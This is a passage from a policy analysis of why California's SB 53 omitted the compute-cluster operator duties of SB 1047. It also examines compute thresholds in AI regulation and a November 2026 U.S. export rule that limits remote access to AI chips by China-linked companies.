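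No public document appears to explain why California left the cluster duties out of SB 53. Several explanations are plausible, and the drafts, the veto message and the letters from industry make some more likely than others.

### What the newer laws use as triggers

| Law | Trigger | Who has duties |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million; clusters of at least 10^20 operations per second | Developers and cluster operators |
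| SB 53 | Models above 10^26 operations; most duties also require revenue above $500 million | Developers |
| RAISE Act, as amended | The same figures as SB 53 | Developers |
| EU AI Act | Models above 10^25 operations, for the strictest duties | Developers |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original run and later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A cloud provider has duties only if it trains such a model itself.

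New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The version passed in June identified large developers by their spending on computing instead of their revenue, but it did not cover cluster operators either.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will. The Commission can also consider other evidence, such as the number of parameters, the energy used in training and the number of business users, but all of it concerns the model. The Act's closest equivalent to a cluster duty is a requirement that the developer protect the model's physical infrastructure against cyberattack. A developer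 that rents its machines would have to arrange this with the provider.

The American capacity threshold of 10^20 operations per second would also have been too high to match the EU's model threshold of 10^25 operations. At 40% utilisation, a cluster with a capacity of about 2.9 × 10^18 operations per second can reach 10^25 operations in 100 days. The EU would have needed a capacity threshold about 35 times lower than the American one to cover every cluster that could do this.

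California's SB 53 dropped section 22604 of SB 1047, the part on cluster operators, but kept the plan for CalCompute, a public cluster for researchers and start-ups. If the legislature provides the money, a group of 14 members is to plan CalCompute and report by 1 January 2027. The report must include an analysis of the state's existing public, private and non-profit cloud infrastructure. This one-off analysis is the closest SB 53 comes to a register of clusters, but the law does not require any company to answer the group's questions.

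### When the duties disappeared

The 27 March 2025 version of SB 53 already lacked the cluster duties. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), that version consisted of whistleblower protections and the plan for CalCompute, both of which had been in SB 1047. Its whistleblower rules covered developers that had trained a model with at least $100 million of computing power. The duties to publish safety plans and report incidents came later.

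Legislators therefore do not seem to have dropped the cluster duties as a concession in the final negotiations. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis from that September, lists 13 ways in which they had narrowed the bill in response to opponents, such as removing independent audits and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. None of the 13 concerns clusters. The committee's staff knew about the earlier duties, because the same analysis describes them and the penalties for operators who broke them, but it does not explain why the new bill had no equivalent.

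Any explanation therefore has to fit a choice that Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, had probably made by March 2025.

### The veto message

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) mentioned companies that provide computing power only once, when summarising the bill. He did not object to screening customers, keeping records about them or being able to shut them down.

His main objection was that SB 1047 used cost and computation to decide which models to regulate. He thought smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and criticised the bill for applying regardless of whether a system was used in high-risk settings or handled sensitive data. This objection applies indirectly to the screening duty, which depended on the same definition of a covered model.

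But a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. Since he accepted that threshold for developers, his earlier objection to it is a weak explanation for leaving out cluster operators. His objection to the thresholds in SB 1047 is documented, but any connection to the missing cluster duties is an inference.

Newsom also wanted regulation to be based on "empirical evidence and science". This could have been an argument against customer screening, which was largely untested for AI computing, but he did not make it.

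### The California report

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced a group of experts to advise the state on AI policy. Its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), came out on 17 June 2025. It sets out eight principles, which favour public disclosure, outside evaluation, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harmful incidents. None is about companies that supply computing power, and the report takes no position on any particular bill.

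The report's influence on SB 53 is well documented. The law's findings cite it, and the duties that legislators added during 2025 follow its recommendations on transparency and incident reports. The report explains these additions better than it explains the omission of cluster duties, because the draft, dated 18 March, came only nine days before the March version of the bill, and the final report came almost three months after that version.

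Legislators also did not follow the report on every point. Bommasani and colleagues cautioned against thresholds based on developer size, because a small company can build an influential and risky model, and industry groups quoted that passage against SB 53. The legislature still made SB 53's main duties depend on revenue, so it could presumably also have added a cluster duty that the report had not recommended.

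Some of the report's criteria would have favoured a cluster trigger. It compares thresholds by how early a company can tell whether it is covered, how easily someone can measure the quantity, and whether outsiders can verify it. Cluster capacity meets all three fairly well. But the report's main advice was to choose a threshold that fits the policy's purpose. If the purpose is to make developers disclose how they manage their models' risks, a threshold based on models is the obvious choice.

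### Opposition from industry

On 6 September 2024, the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) and 13 other business groups asked Newsom to veto SB 1047. One of them was the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon and Google, two of the largest cloud providers. In their letter, the groups called the know-your-customer duties "extremely intrusive and industry-killing" and argued that they violated customers' privacy and security and might drive customers away from American cloud providers (CalChamber, 2024).

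The organisation repeated these objections after the veto. CalChamber's *Risk-Based Regulatory Framework Permits Safe Innovation of AI* (2025), published in January, argues that amendments could not have fixed SB 1047. Anyone drafting a new bill then would have known that cluster duties were likely to meet the same resistance.

The objections were somewhat careless. Both documents criticise a duty to predict whether a customer intends to "deploy" a covered model, although legislators had changed "deploy" to "train" by July 2024. Neither mentions that operators had to screen only their very largest customers, so a reader could easily have concluded that every small business renting a server would face the checks.

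The opposition is documented and, unlike the veto message, was aimed at the cluster duties in particular. One can reasonably infer that this opposition persuaded Wiener to leave them out. The Senate Judiciary Committee received no timely opposition to the March version of SB 53. Leaving out cluster operators had removed one of several disputes, but in September CalChamber and two technology associations still opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. By then their complaints were about the revenue threshold, trade secrets, whistleblowers, penalties and companies that modify other developers' models.

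The cluster duties also had few prominent defenders. The Assembly privacy committee's June 2024 analysis of SB 1047 quotes three letters of support, all about models. CalCompute had a more obvious constituency in the University of California, which supported SB 53. The bill directs the planners to try to place CalCompute there.

### The federal government's role

SB 1047 defined a computing cluster by the same capacity and network speed as Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. If the March version of SB 53 had kept that definition, California would have been using one that the federal government had already abandoned.

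Most of the evidence, however, is against the revocation as an explanation. SB 1047 had written out the figures instead of referring to the order, so they did not depend on it. SB 53 kept the model threshold of 10^26 operations, which had also been in the order. Wiener treated the change of federal policy as a reason for California to do more. In a statement in the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, he accused the new administration of "shredding the guardrails" on AI. No document cites the revocation as a reason for dropping the cluster duties, so this explanation is an inference.

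Legislators may also have seen the screening of cloud customers as a federal responsibility. CalChamber argued that AI safety was a global issue "warranting federal solutions", and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) said SB 1047 would duplicate federal efforts. Both were objecting to the bill as a whole. CalChamber did not apply its argument to customer screening specifically, although the argument was strongest there because BIS had already proposed checks on foreign customers.

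The overlap was only partial, because the BIS proposal would not have required checks on American customers who trained large models. Newsom disagreed with people who thought California had no role in regulating the national security implications of AI, and he thought a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress did not act.

A stronger version of the argument, which none of these documents makes, concerns jurisdiction. Section 22604 applied to anyone operating a large cluster and was not limited to clusters in California. Many of the largest sites are in other states, such as Colossus in Tennessee. A duty limited to California would have missed them, while a duty on operators elsewhere might have led to a lawsuit over the limits of the state's powers. California has clearer authority over the leading developers because many are based there. This could have influenced the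 drafting, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

### A narrower law

Legislators clearly wanted SB 53 to do less than SB 1047. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called it "much narrower than its predecessor", and the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) describes a "narrower, transparency-focused approach". SB 53 left out SB 1047's new state board, its requirement that developers be able to shut their models down and its ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. The omission of the cluster duties may need no separate explanation, since SB 53 dropped most of SB 1047's other requirements too.

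Legislators probably left cluster duties out of SB 53 to regulate fewer parties and activities, not to shorten the bill. SB 53 is 16 pages long, and its plan for CalCompute alone is longer than SB 1047's section on cluster operators.

SB 53 also mostly turned existing practice into law. Senator Scott Wiener's office said in a press release, *What They Are Saying*, that the bill gave legal force to developers' voluntary commitments to test models and adopt safety protocols. Anthropic, which supported the bill, contrasted the bill's disclosure requirements with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. Requiring cloud providers to ask large customers what they planned to train would have imposed a new duty on a different group of companies.

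Cluster operators' records would also have been more useful for enforcing SB 1047 than SB 53. SB 1047 required developers to take precautions before they began training, when outsiders might not know that a large run was planned. An operator's records could have helped the Attorney General find a developer who had ignored the rules. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a model, and a release is hard to hide.

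This reasoning does not cover everything in SB 53. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and the duty to report incidents applies to unreleased models too. A company that concealed a large training run could avoid both duties. Cluster operators' records would still have helped to find such a company.

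The preference for a narrow law is probably the best single explanation for the omission of cluster duties, because it also fits the March draft and the many other omissions. The preference is documented, but its application to clusters is an inference. Industry opposition probably contributed too, since cluster duties would have brought cloud providers into the dispute, and the information those duties produced would have been less necessary for a transparency law.

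### What California gave up

SB 1047 would have given California's Attorney General access to cluster operators' records of their largest customers, and required operators to be able to shut those customers down. It would not have given the state a register of clusters, so the loss was smaller than it might seem.

Under SB 53, an official who suspects that a company has secretly trained a large model would probably have to start with the company. The official might also be able to demand billing records from the company's cloud provider through an ordinary investigation. Those records might not show what the company planned to use the chips for, and the provider might not have kept them for the seven years that SB 1047 would have required.

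The disclosures that SB 53 requires from developers do not fill this gap, because they need not include the training compute, the cluster or the company that owned it. A report on a new model has to include the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and explain how far outside evaluators were involved. If a developer decides that its model took 9 × 10^25 operations to train and is therefore exempt, outsiders have no figure to check.

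Incident reports are also a limited substitute. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If hackers copied a model from a rented data centre but had not yet hurt anyone with it, neither the developer nor the cloud provider would have to report the theft. A cloud provider that learned of a more serious incident could arguably report it as a member of the public, but it would have no duty to.

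SB 53's whistleblower protections are similarly limited. They cover a developer's own employees whose work involves the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer at a cloud company who noticed a huge undeclared training run would have to rely on older laws. Legislators also removed contractors from the protections before passing the bill.

The EU gets more of the relevant information, but only from developers. Its AI Act requires them to document the computation, time and energy used for training, and to give regulators this documentation on request. Without cluster records, a regulator would have to rely mainly on the developer's own evidence to check these figures. Companies also disclose their safety plans to the EU in private, while SB 53 makes them publish a less detailed version, according to Senator Scott Wiener's press release.

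By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the state's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must consider how early a company can tell that it is covered, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify the result. A test based on the computing capacity a developer owns or rents could do well on all three, and it might identify large developers better than revenue does. But the review covers only developers and their models, so the legislature would probably have to pass another bill to bring back duties for cluster operators.

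### Energy reports from data centres

Governments still require reports about data centres for other purposes. Since 2024, the EU's revised Energy Efficiency Directive has required data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report each year to a European database. The reports cover, among other things, energy and water use, how much waste heat is reused and how much of the energy is renewable. Like a cluster trigger, this duty depends on the size of the installation and not on what runs there, but it applies to much smaller sites. At Colossus's power use per chip, 500 kilowatts would power about 330 H100s, less than 1% of the number needed for 10^20 operations per second at 8 bits.

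However, electricity use is only a rough guide to AI computing capacity. A site that draws 100 megawatts may hold tens of thousands of AI accelerators, or it may hold ordinary servers that store photographs and run websites. Newer chips also perform more operations per unit of energy, so a site can greatly increase its capacity without using more power. The operators also report server performance, but the measure was designed for ordinary servers. They do not have to say who their largest customers are or whether anyone is training a model.

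Annual reports are also too slow for monitoring AI development, because they describe the previous year and a very large training run may take only a month. The EU publishes only totals and keeps the figures for individual sites confidential. Those figures could still help an AI regulator decide which operators to question, much as Epoch AI uses power estimates to study large sites, but the regulator would first need permission to see them.

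## Capacity thresholds in export controls, 2025 and 2026

Cluster duties disappeared from American AI safety bills, but a capacity threshold has come into force through export controls, the rules on who may receive American technology abroad. Since 19 November 2026, a supplier has needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s, compared with about 101,000 for the 10^20 threshold, counted at 16 bits.

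### Total processing performance

Export controls measure a chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers

The calculation uses the chip's theoretical peak speed and follows the same rules on multiply-and-add and sparsity as BIS's 2024 reporting proposal. If a chip works at several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest result. An H100's TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 at 8 bits, and the 16-bit result is the same.

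Under the export regulations, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, licence applicants calculate a shipment's "aggregate TPP" by adding up the TPP of its chips. The calculation does not include network speed.

At 15,832 TPP per H100, the export limit of 12 million TPP equals about 758 H100s, which could together perform 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second at 16 bits. The 10^20 threshold is 100 million trillion operations per second. Multiplying that by 16 bits gives 1.6 billion TPP, or about 133 times the export limit. At 8 bits, the threshold is about 67 times the limit.

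| Threshold | TPP | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| November 2026 export rule | 12 million | 760 |
| AI Diffusion Rule, small orders per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| AI Diffusion Rule, quota per country | 790 million | 50,000 |
| 10^20 operations per second at 8 bits | 800 million | 50,500 |
| AI Diffusion Rule, doubled quota | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| 10^20 operations per second at 16 bits | 1.6 billion | 101,000 |

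Based on the price and power use per chip of xAI's Colossus, 760 H100s would cost about $27 million and need just over one megawatt. About 300 newer chips, each 2.5 times as fast, would reach the limit.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule divided countries into three groups. It let close allies buy chips fairly freely, kept strict controls on China and other embargoed countries, and gave every other country a quota. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* puts the quota at 790 million TPP, which a country could double by giving the US government certain assurances.

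These figures are very close to the 10^20 threshold at 8 and 16 bits, but the quota counted all the advanced chips that a country imported under it over a period, even if buyers spread them across hundreds of sites. A country could therefore have used up its quota without having any cluster that the 2023 order would have covered.

Small orders were exempt up to 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year. *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75*, a notice to exporters, describes such quantities as well below the amount needed to train the most advanced models. The text published by BIS required the buyer to certify that it had not already received that much under the exemption that year. Buyers in China and the other embargoed countries could not use the exemption.

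Large companies with government approval to build data centres around the world faced another limit. According to the regulations on CustomsMobile, they could place no more than 25% of their AI computing power, measured in aggregate TPP, outside a list of favoured countries. Each company would have had to add up every advanced chip that it and its parent and subsidiary companies owned. This total is similar to the company-wide total that could have replaced the order's rules on networking and location.

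None of these limits had any practical effect. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* gives 15 May 2025 as the general compliance date. That month, after industry and allied governments protested, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026.

### Between the two rules

In May 2025 BIS also issued guidance on supplying chips to cloud providers. A supplier might need a licence if it knew that a foreign provider would use the chips to train AI models for companies based in China, and that the models would support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The guidance had no capacity threshold, so the intended use of the chips mattered rather than their number. By February 2026, Morgan Lewis was telling clients in *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data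 Center Projects* (2026) that the government expected data centres to investigate their customers in return for access to controlled technology.

The decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule also left it unclear whether suppliers needed a licence to sell chips to Chinese companies' offices and subsidiaries outside China. In guidance dated 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) told exporters to seek licences for these sales too. Genuine data centre operators could keep using chips they already had "until further notice". According to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, it was unclear how many chips companies had exported during the year this route was open.

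The government was meanwhile relaxing its policy on sales to China itself. Under a January 2026 rule, BIS (2026) decides case by case whether to license exports to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory speed. An H100's TPP is below that figure. As a condition of the licence, the buyer must check who will use the chips remotely. The administration also drafted a rule on chip exports worldwide, but withdrew it in March 2026.

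Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* reports that the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026. BIS issued the November rule under existing law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

### How the November rule reaches remote access

Until then, BIS had treated cloud computing as largely outside export controls. It took this position in a 2009 advisory opinion and confirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not import a chip could generally rent the same chip in another country. In Wiley's view, the new rule considerably narrows BIS's earlier position but does not reverse it.

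It does so by requiring a licence to export advanced chips, reexport them from one foreign country to another, or transfer them within a foreign country. The requirement applies when the person exporting or moving the chips knows that a data centre will use them to provide a "significant" volume of computing to the listed companies. "Significant" means more than 12 million aggregate TPP. As in the 2024 cloud proposal, BIS's term "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that the chips will be used this way.

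Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that suppliers cannot rely on the usual exemption for foreign products with only a small share of American content. If a manufacturer in Taiwan builds American chips into its own servers, the rule still applies to the chips.

CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) wrongly describes the data centres as being in the embargoed countries. The customer must be based in one of those countries or have a parent company there, but the data centre can be elsewhere, such as in Norway or Japan.

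The rule probably does not cover data centres in the United States. Delivering chips from a warehouse in Texas to a data centre in Virginia is not an export, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) refers in its summary to "overseas data centers". A Chinese company that rents 5,000 chips in Virginia therefore seems to fall outside the rule. The 2024 cloud proposal would at least have required the American provider to identify this customer, but BIS never finished it.

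Part of the November rule has no capacity threshold. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. Sales to American companies in these countries are exempt if the supplier reports them. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, describes the reports as monthly. The government will therefore learn regularly about new chips for American-owned data centres there, although the 2023 order's broader duty to report clusters is gone.

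### Per customer or in total

It is unclear whether the 12 million TPP limit applies to each listed customer or to all of them together. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the licence requirement concerns computing power supplied "to or for an entity", but it refers to "companies" when explaining what happens if a data centre later changes its business. The law firm Wiley describes computing supplied to "an entity", while Morrison Foerster, another firm, refers to "companies" and applies the limit to access at a data centre as a whole.

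Consider a data centre with 5,000 H100s that rents 400 to each of three unrelated Chinese companies and the rest to European ones.

| What counts towards the limit | H100s | TPP | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each listed customer separately | 400 | 6.3 million | No |
| All listed customers together | 1,200 | 19 million | Yes |
| The whole data centre | 5,000 | 79 million | Yes |

The rule's purpose does not settle whether a provider's customers should be counted separately or together. Counting them separately would let a provider rent 750 chips to each of 100 Chinese companies, or 75,000 in all, without a licence, which looks like a large gap. But BIS's stated aim is to stop companies from training advanced models, and 100 companies that do not work together cannot use those chips to train one large model. Counting them together would restrict a lot of ordinary business that has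 little to do with that aim.

Counting all the listed customers together is probably the better reading, because the limit applies to what a data centre provides. It is also the safer method for an operator. Counting every chip in the data centre is hard to defend, since a licence would then depend on chips that only European customers use.

When customers share a pool of machines, it may be unclear how much computing each one can use. If the provider's software can assign any of 5,000 chips to a Chinese customer, an official might argue that the customer has access to all of them. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing that serves listed customers from the rest, which would make it much easier to prove how much those customers can use.

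The length of the rental also matters little, because TPP is a rate. A customer who rents 7,600 H100s for one day is ten times over the limit but uses about 182,000 chip-hours, while a customer who rents 700 for a year stays below the limit and uses about 6.1 million. BIS could have limited chip-hours instead, which would be closer to what a customer needs to train a model, but the operator would then have known only during the rental whether it needed a licence.

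### Linked data centers

The rule counts "linked data centers" together, so an operator cannot stay below the limit simply by dividing a customer's chips between two of them. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data "as a unified whole". Two linked sites that each supply 500 H100s to Chinese customers provide 7.9 million TPP each and 15.8 million together, so the operator needs a licence.

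This test depends on how the operator runs the sites and sets no minimum link speed, whereas the earlier American texts set one of 100 or 300 Gbit/s. It would cover sites that train a model together over slow links, which those texts would have missed. It would also cover sites that never train models together, because large cloud companies routinely move work between data centres and keep copies of customers' files in several places. A global cloud company may therefore have to treat much of its network as one data centre.

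However, the rule does not seem to add together sites that belong to unrelated providers. A Chinese developer could rent 700 H100s from each of 12 companies, for a total of 8,400, slightly more than MiniMax could have rented for a year with its research budget. It could use them for separate experiments or, with low-communication methods, for a single training run. If each provider has no other Chinese customers and doesn't know about the other rentals, none would need a licence.

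The earlier proposals had a similar gap, but the low export limit makes this one harder to exploit. A developer would need 143 providers to assemble 100,000 H100s in lots of 700.

### Finding out who the customer is

Under the export rule, an operator has to identify its customers before it can calculate whether the rule applies. The 2023 order let an owner calculate whether its cluster was over the threshold without knowing anything about its customers, and SB 1047 would have required customer screening as a consequence of passing a threshold.

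The Bureau of Industry and Security requires data centres and chip exporters to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers. They must check whether anyone in the listed countries directly or indirectly owns or controls the customer. The test for requiring a licence is narrower and depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered. A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company clearly meets this test. A Singapore company in which a Chinese investor holds 30% probably does not, unless the investor's control makes it the ultimate parent. An American company's office in Shanghai does not meet the test either, because the company is headquartered in the United States.

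A data centre with fewer than 760 H100s and no linked sites can skip the calculation, since it could not exceed the limit even if all its customers were Chinese. A larger one has to check at least enough customers that the rest together could not exceed the limit. A data centre with 5,000 H100s would need to establish that customers not on the list were using more than 4,200 of them.

The words "to or for" and "directly or indirectly" extend the rule to intermediaries. Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, cites a New York Times report that a firm called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips on behalf of Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. In an arrangement like that, a landlord who checked only the name on the lease would see Speedmatrix, but the new rule would also require the landlord to ask whom Speedmatrix was working for.

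### Existing services and changes of use

The rule treats some changes of use as transfers, so a data centre that already has its chips may need a licence before it begins to serve a listed company, even if no new chips are shipped. For example, if a data centre in Norway bought 2,000 H100s for European customers and now wants to rent them all to a Chinese developer, its owner or operator has to get a licence first. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even to someone who took no part in the original purchase.

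A provider that rents 600 H100s to Chinese customers needs no licence under this part of the rule, but it would presumably need one if it added another 200, which would take it over the limit. The rule's effect is less clear if a Chinese company buys a European one that already rents 2,000 chips, because the customer then has a Chinese parent even though nothing has changed at the data centre. An operator that learned of the takeover would be unwise to continue without asking BIS.

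Data centres that were providing more than the limit before the rule came out have 90 days from 19 November 2026, or until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". This is a weaker threat than a fine, but it matters to a business that needs to buy new chips every few years, more than to one willing to use its existing chips until they wear out. A separate provision gives some shipments already in transit about 30 days to arrive.

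BIS will consider licence applications case by case, so the rule is not a complete ban. A Chinese company might be able to rent 2,000 chips abroad with a licence, just as it might now get permission to import certain chips into China.

### The exemption for recommender systems

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. BIS reasons that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. A threshold based on capacity alone would needlessly cover the large clusters that run them.

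Proving what the chips do is difficult. A recommender system can run on the same kind of chips that train language models, and a customer could switch between them without telling the provider. An operator relying on the exemption would need a promise from the customer, technical monitoring or both. The monitoring methods tested so far are better at recognising training than at telling one commercial purpose from another. Recommender systems also have to be trained, so detecting training would not show that the customer had broken its promise.

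### Comparison with the earlier duties

| | Executive Order 14110 | SB 1047 | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Owner of a cluster, or anyone acquiring or developing one | Operator of a cluster | Supplier of chips, and the data centre if its use changes |
| What counts | All the capacity in a cluster | All the capacity in a cluster, then each customer's use | Capacity supplied to listed companies |
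| Threshold in TPP, at 16 bits | 1.6 billion | 1.6 billion | 12 million |
| How machines or sites add up | One data centre with links over 100 Gbit/s | Links over 100 Gbit/s | Sites that operate as a unified whole |
| Main duty | Report the cluster | Identify and question customers | Get a licence |
| Does the customer's nationality matter? | No | No | Yes |
| Status | Revoked | Vetoed | In force |

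Export controls restrict who gets a technology, so the trigger includes the customer's identity. The 2023 order and SB 1047 were partly about dangers that arise no matter who trains the model. For example, an American company's model might help someone make a biological weapon, and a rule that applied only to Chinese customers would not cover that case. The export rule places no duty on an American developer, even one with a million chips, and does not require anyone to test a model.

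The export rule is also more burdensome than the order was. A supplier has to wait for BIS to decide and may be refused, whereas a company that had to report a cluster under the order could go on building it. Because BIS can refuse before the chips arrive, it does not have to wait for a customer to start a large training run and then try to stop it.

### Why the export limit is so low

A cluster of 760 H100s is too small to train a leading model in a useful time. At 16 bits and 40% utilisation, it would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. In 100 days it could perform about 2.6 × 10^24, roughly a quarter of the EU's threshold for models with systemic risk. Under BIS's previous rule, an order could have more than twice this computing power and still count as small.

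However, a limit set just below what a leading training run needs would have been of little use for this purpose. At the 10^20 threshold, a data centre could rent about 100,000 H100s to a Chinese developer without a licence, and the developer could reach 10^26 operations in 29 days. Even under a limit of 10,000 chips, the developer could still rent a great deal of computing power for research, or divide a large run among a few providers.

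BIS wants to restrict running advanced models as well as training them. Its summary emphasises companies that train them, but its explanation refers to the computing power needed for "training or running" them. A developer can use a few hundred chips to serve a finished model to many people, or to run agents that look for flaws in software. Even a fairly small Chinese developer such as MiniMax would need a licence to do all its work at one foreign site.

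The low limit is practical because it counts only chips that serve listed companies. If a threshold of 12 million TPP applied to every cluster in the world, officials would have far too much paperwork to process. A data centre with no customers from the listed countries needs no licence under this part of the rule, whatever its size, but it must still check who its customers are.

### BIS's case for the rule

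The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defends the remote-access control mainly on grounds of consistency. In its press release, BIS (2026) describes the aim as bringing the protections on remote access into line with those on physical shipments. Suppliers already needed a licence to send advanced chips to companies based in China, wherever those companies wanted to use them. BIS calls the remote-access control a "logical extension", because a company that rents a chip can do much the same work as one that owns it.

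It also lists possible harms, including better weapons, cyber-espionage, theft of algorithms and disinformation. The documents use the term "super intelligence" because a presidential order now requires it in place of "artificial intelligence". The argument does not depend on AI being far more capable than people.

The consistency argument is persuasive if the original restrictions are right. If the government has good reason to keep 2,000 chips out of a Chinese company's building, it makes little sense to let the company use the same chips in Malaysia over the internet. But the resulting rules are not fully consistent, because a supplier needs a licence to send a Chinese company even one advanced chip, while the company can rent up to 760 without one.

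### Objections

Critics first noticed how BIS had made the rule. The press release describes it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. CyberScoop reports that BIS also put the 132-page rule into force without first asking for comments. Months of notice would have let companies rush chips abroad before the deadline, but would also have let operators point out that it was unclear how to count customers.

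A more substantial complaint concerns the legal status of data centre deployments that served Chinese companies before November 2026. Morrison Foerster describes BIS's assertions on this point as "significant but contestable". Operators can cite BIS's 2009 and 2014 opinions, which treated cloud computing as outside the export rules, and the May 2026 guidance, which let genuine operators keep using their chips. Wiley likewise concludes that American export controls did not previously prohibit data centres from providing this kind of remote access.

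BIS might answer that some of these deployments were never ordinary cloud services. A firm that bought chips solely for one Chinese company to use may have needed a licence under the old rules. That could be true in particular cases, but it would be unfair to treat every provider with a large Chinese customer the same way. The 90-day period suggests that BIS wants most of these providers to apply for licences, though a provider might hesitate to describe past conduct in an application if the government considers that conduct unlawful.

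Enforcement is the most serious practical problem. BIS has to find out who uses machines in other countries, often through several layers of companies. It relies heavily on operators to investigate their own customers, but an operator that uncovers a problem may lose its largest contract. BIS responds partly by threatening to impose import restrictions and stricter export rules on countries that tolerate evasion, and to blacklist the companies involved. Malaysia's government is preparing an advisory for data centre operators, according to Tan, after the United States targeted firms there.

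Remote access may also be a smaller problem than smuggling. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) summarizes an article in which the research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips requiring more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China. At Colossus's power use per chip, that would be about a million chips, or 1,300 times the export limit. If the estimate is even roughly right, a Chinese developer that cannot rent chips in Johor may be able to use smuggled ones in China. The new licences for shipments to Southeast Asia and Brazil address smuggling more directly than the capacity threshold does.

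### The first weeks

On 17 November, before the rule had taken effect, China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

The commercial effects were quick. By early December, SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Nvidia had reportedly told its partners to stop shipping AI servers to four countries in Southeast Asia, and banks had paused related loans. The capacity threshold's contribution is hard to determine. A halt to all shipments to a country looks more like a response to the new licence requirement for that country.

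SemiAnalysis also expects Chinese developers to train more of their models at home and use foreign data centres to run them. This would fit the rule, because a large training run needs many chips working together and is therefore hard to keep below 12 million TPP per provider. Separate copies of a finished model don't need to communicate, so a company can spread them across many small, unrelated sites with 700 chips each.

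BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies consider commenting on the threshold and the method of adding up sites. The deadline for existing services comes four weeks after comments close, so operators will probably have to decide how to count their Chinese customers before BIS tells them how.
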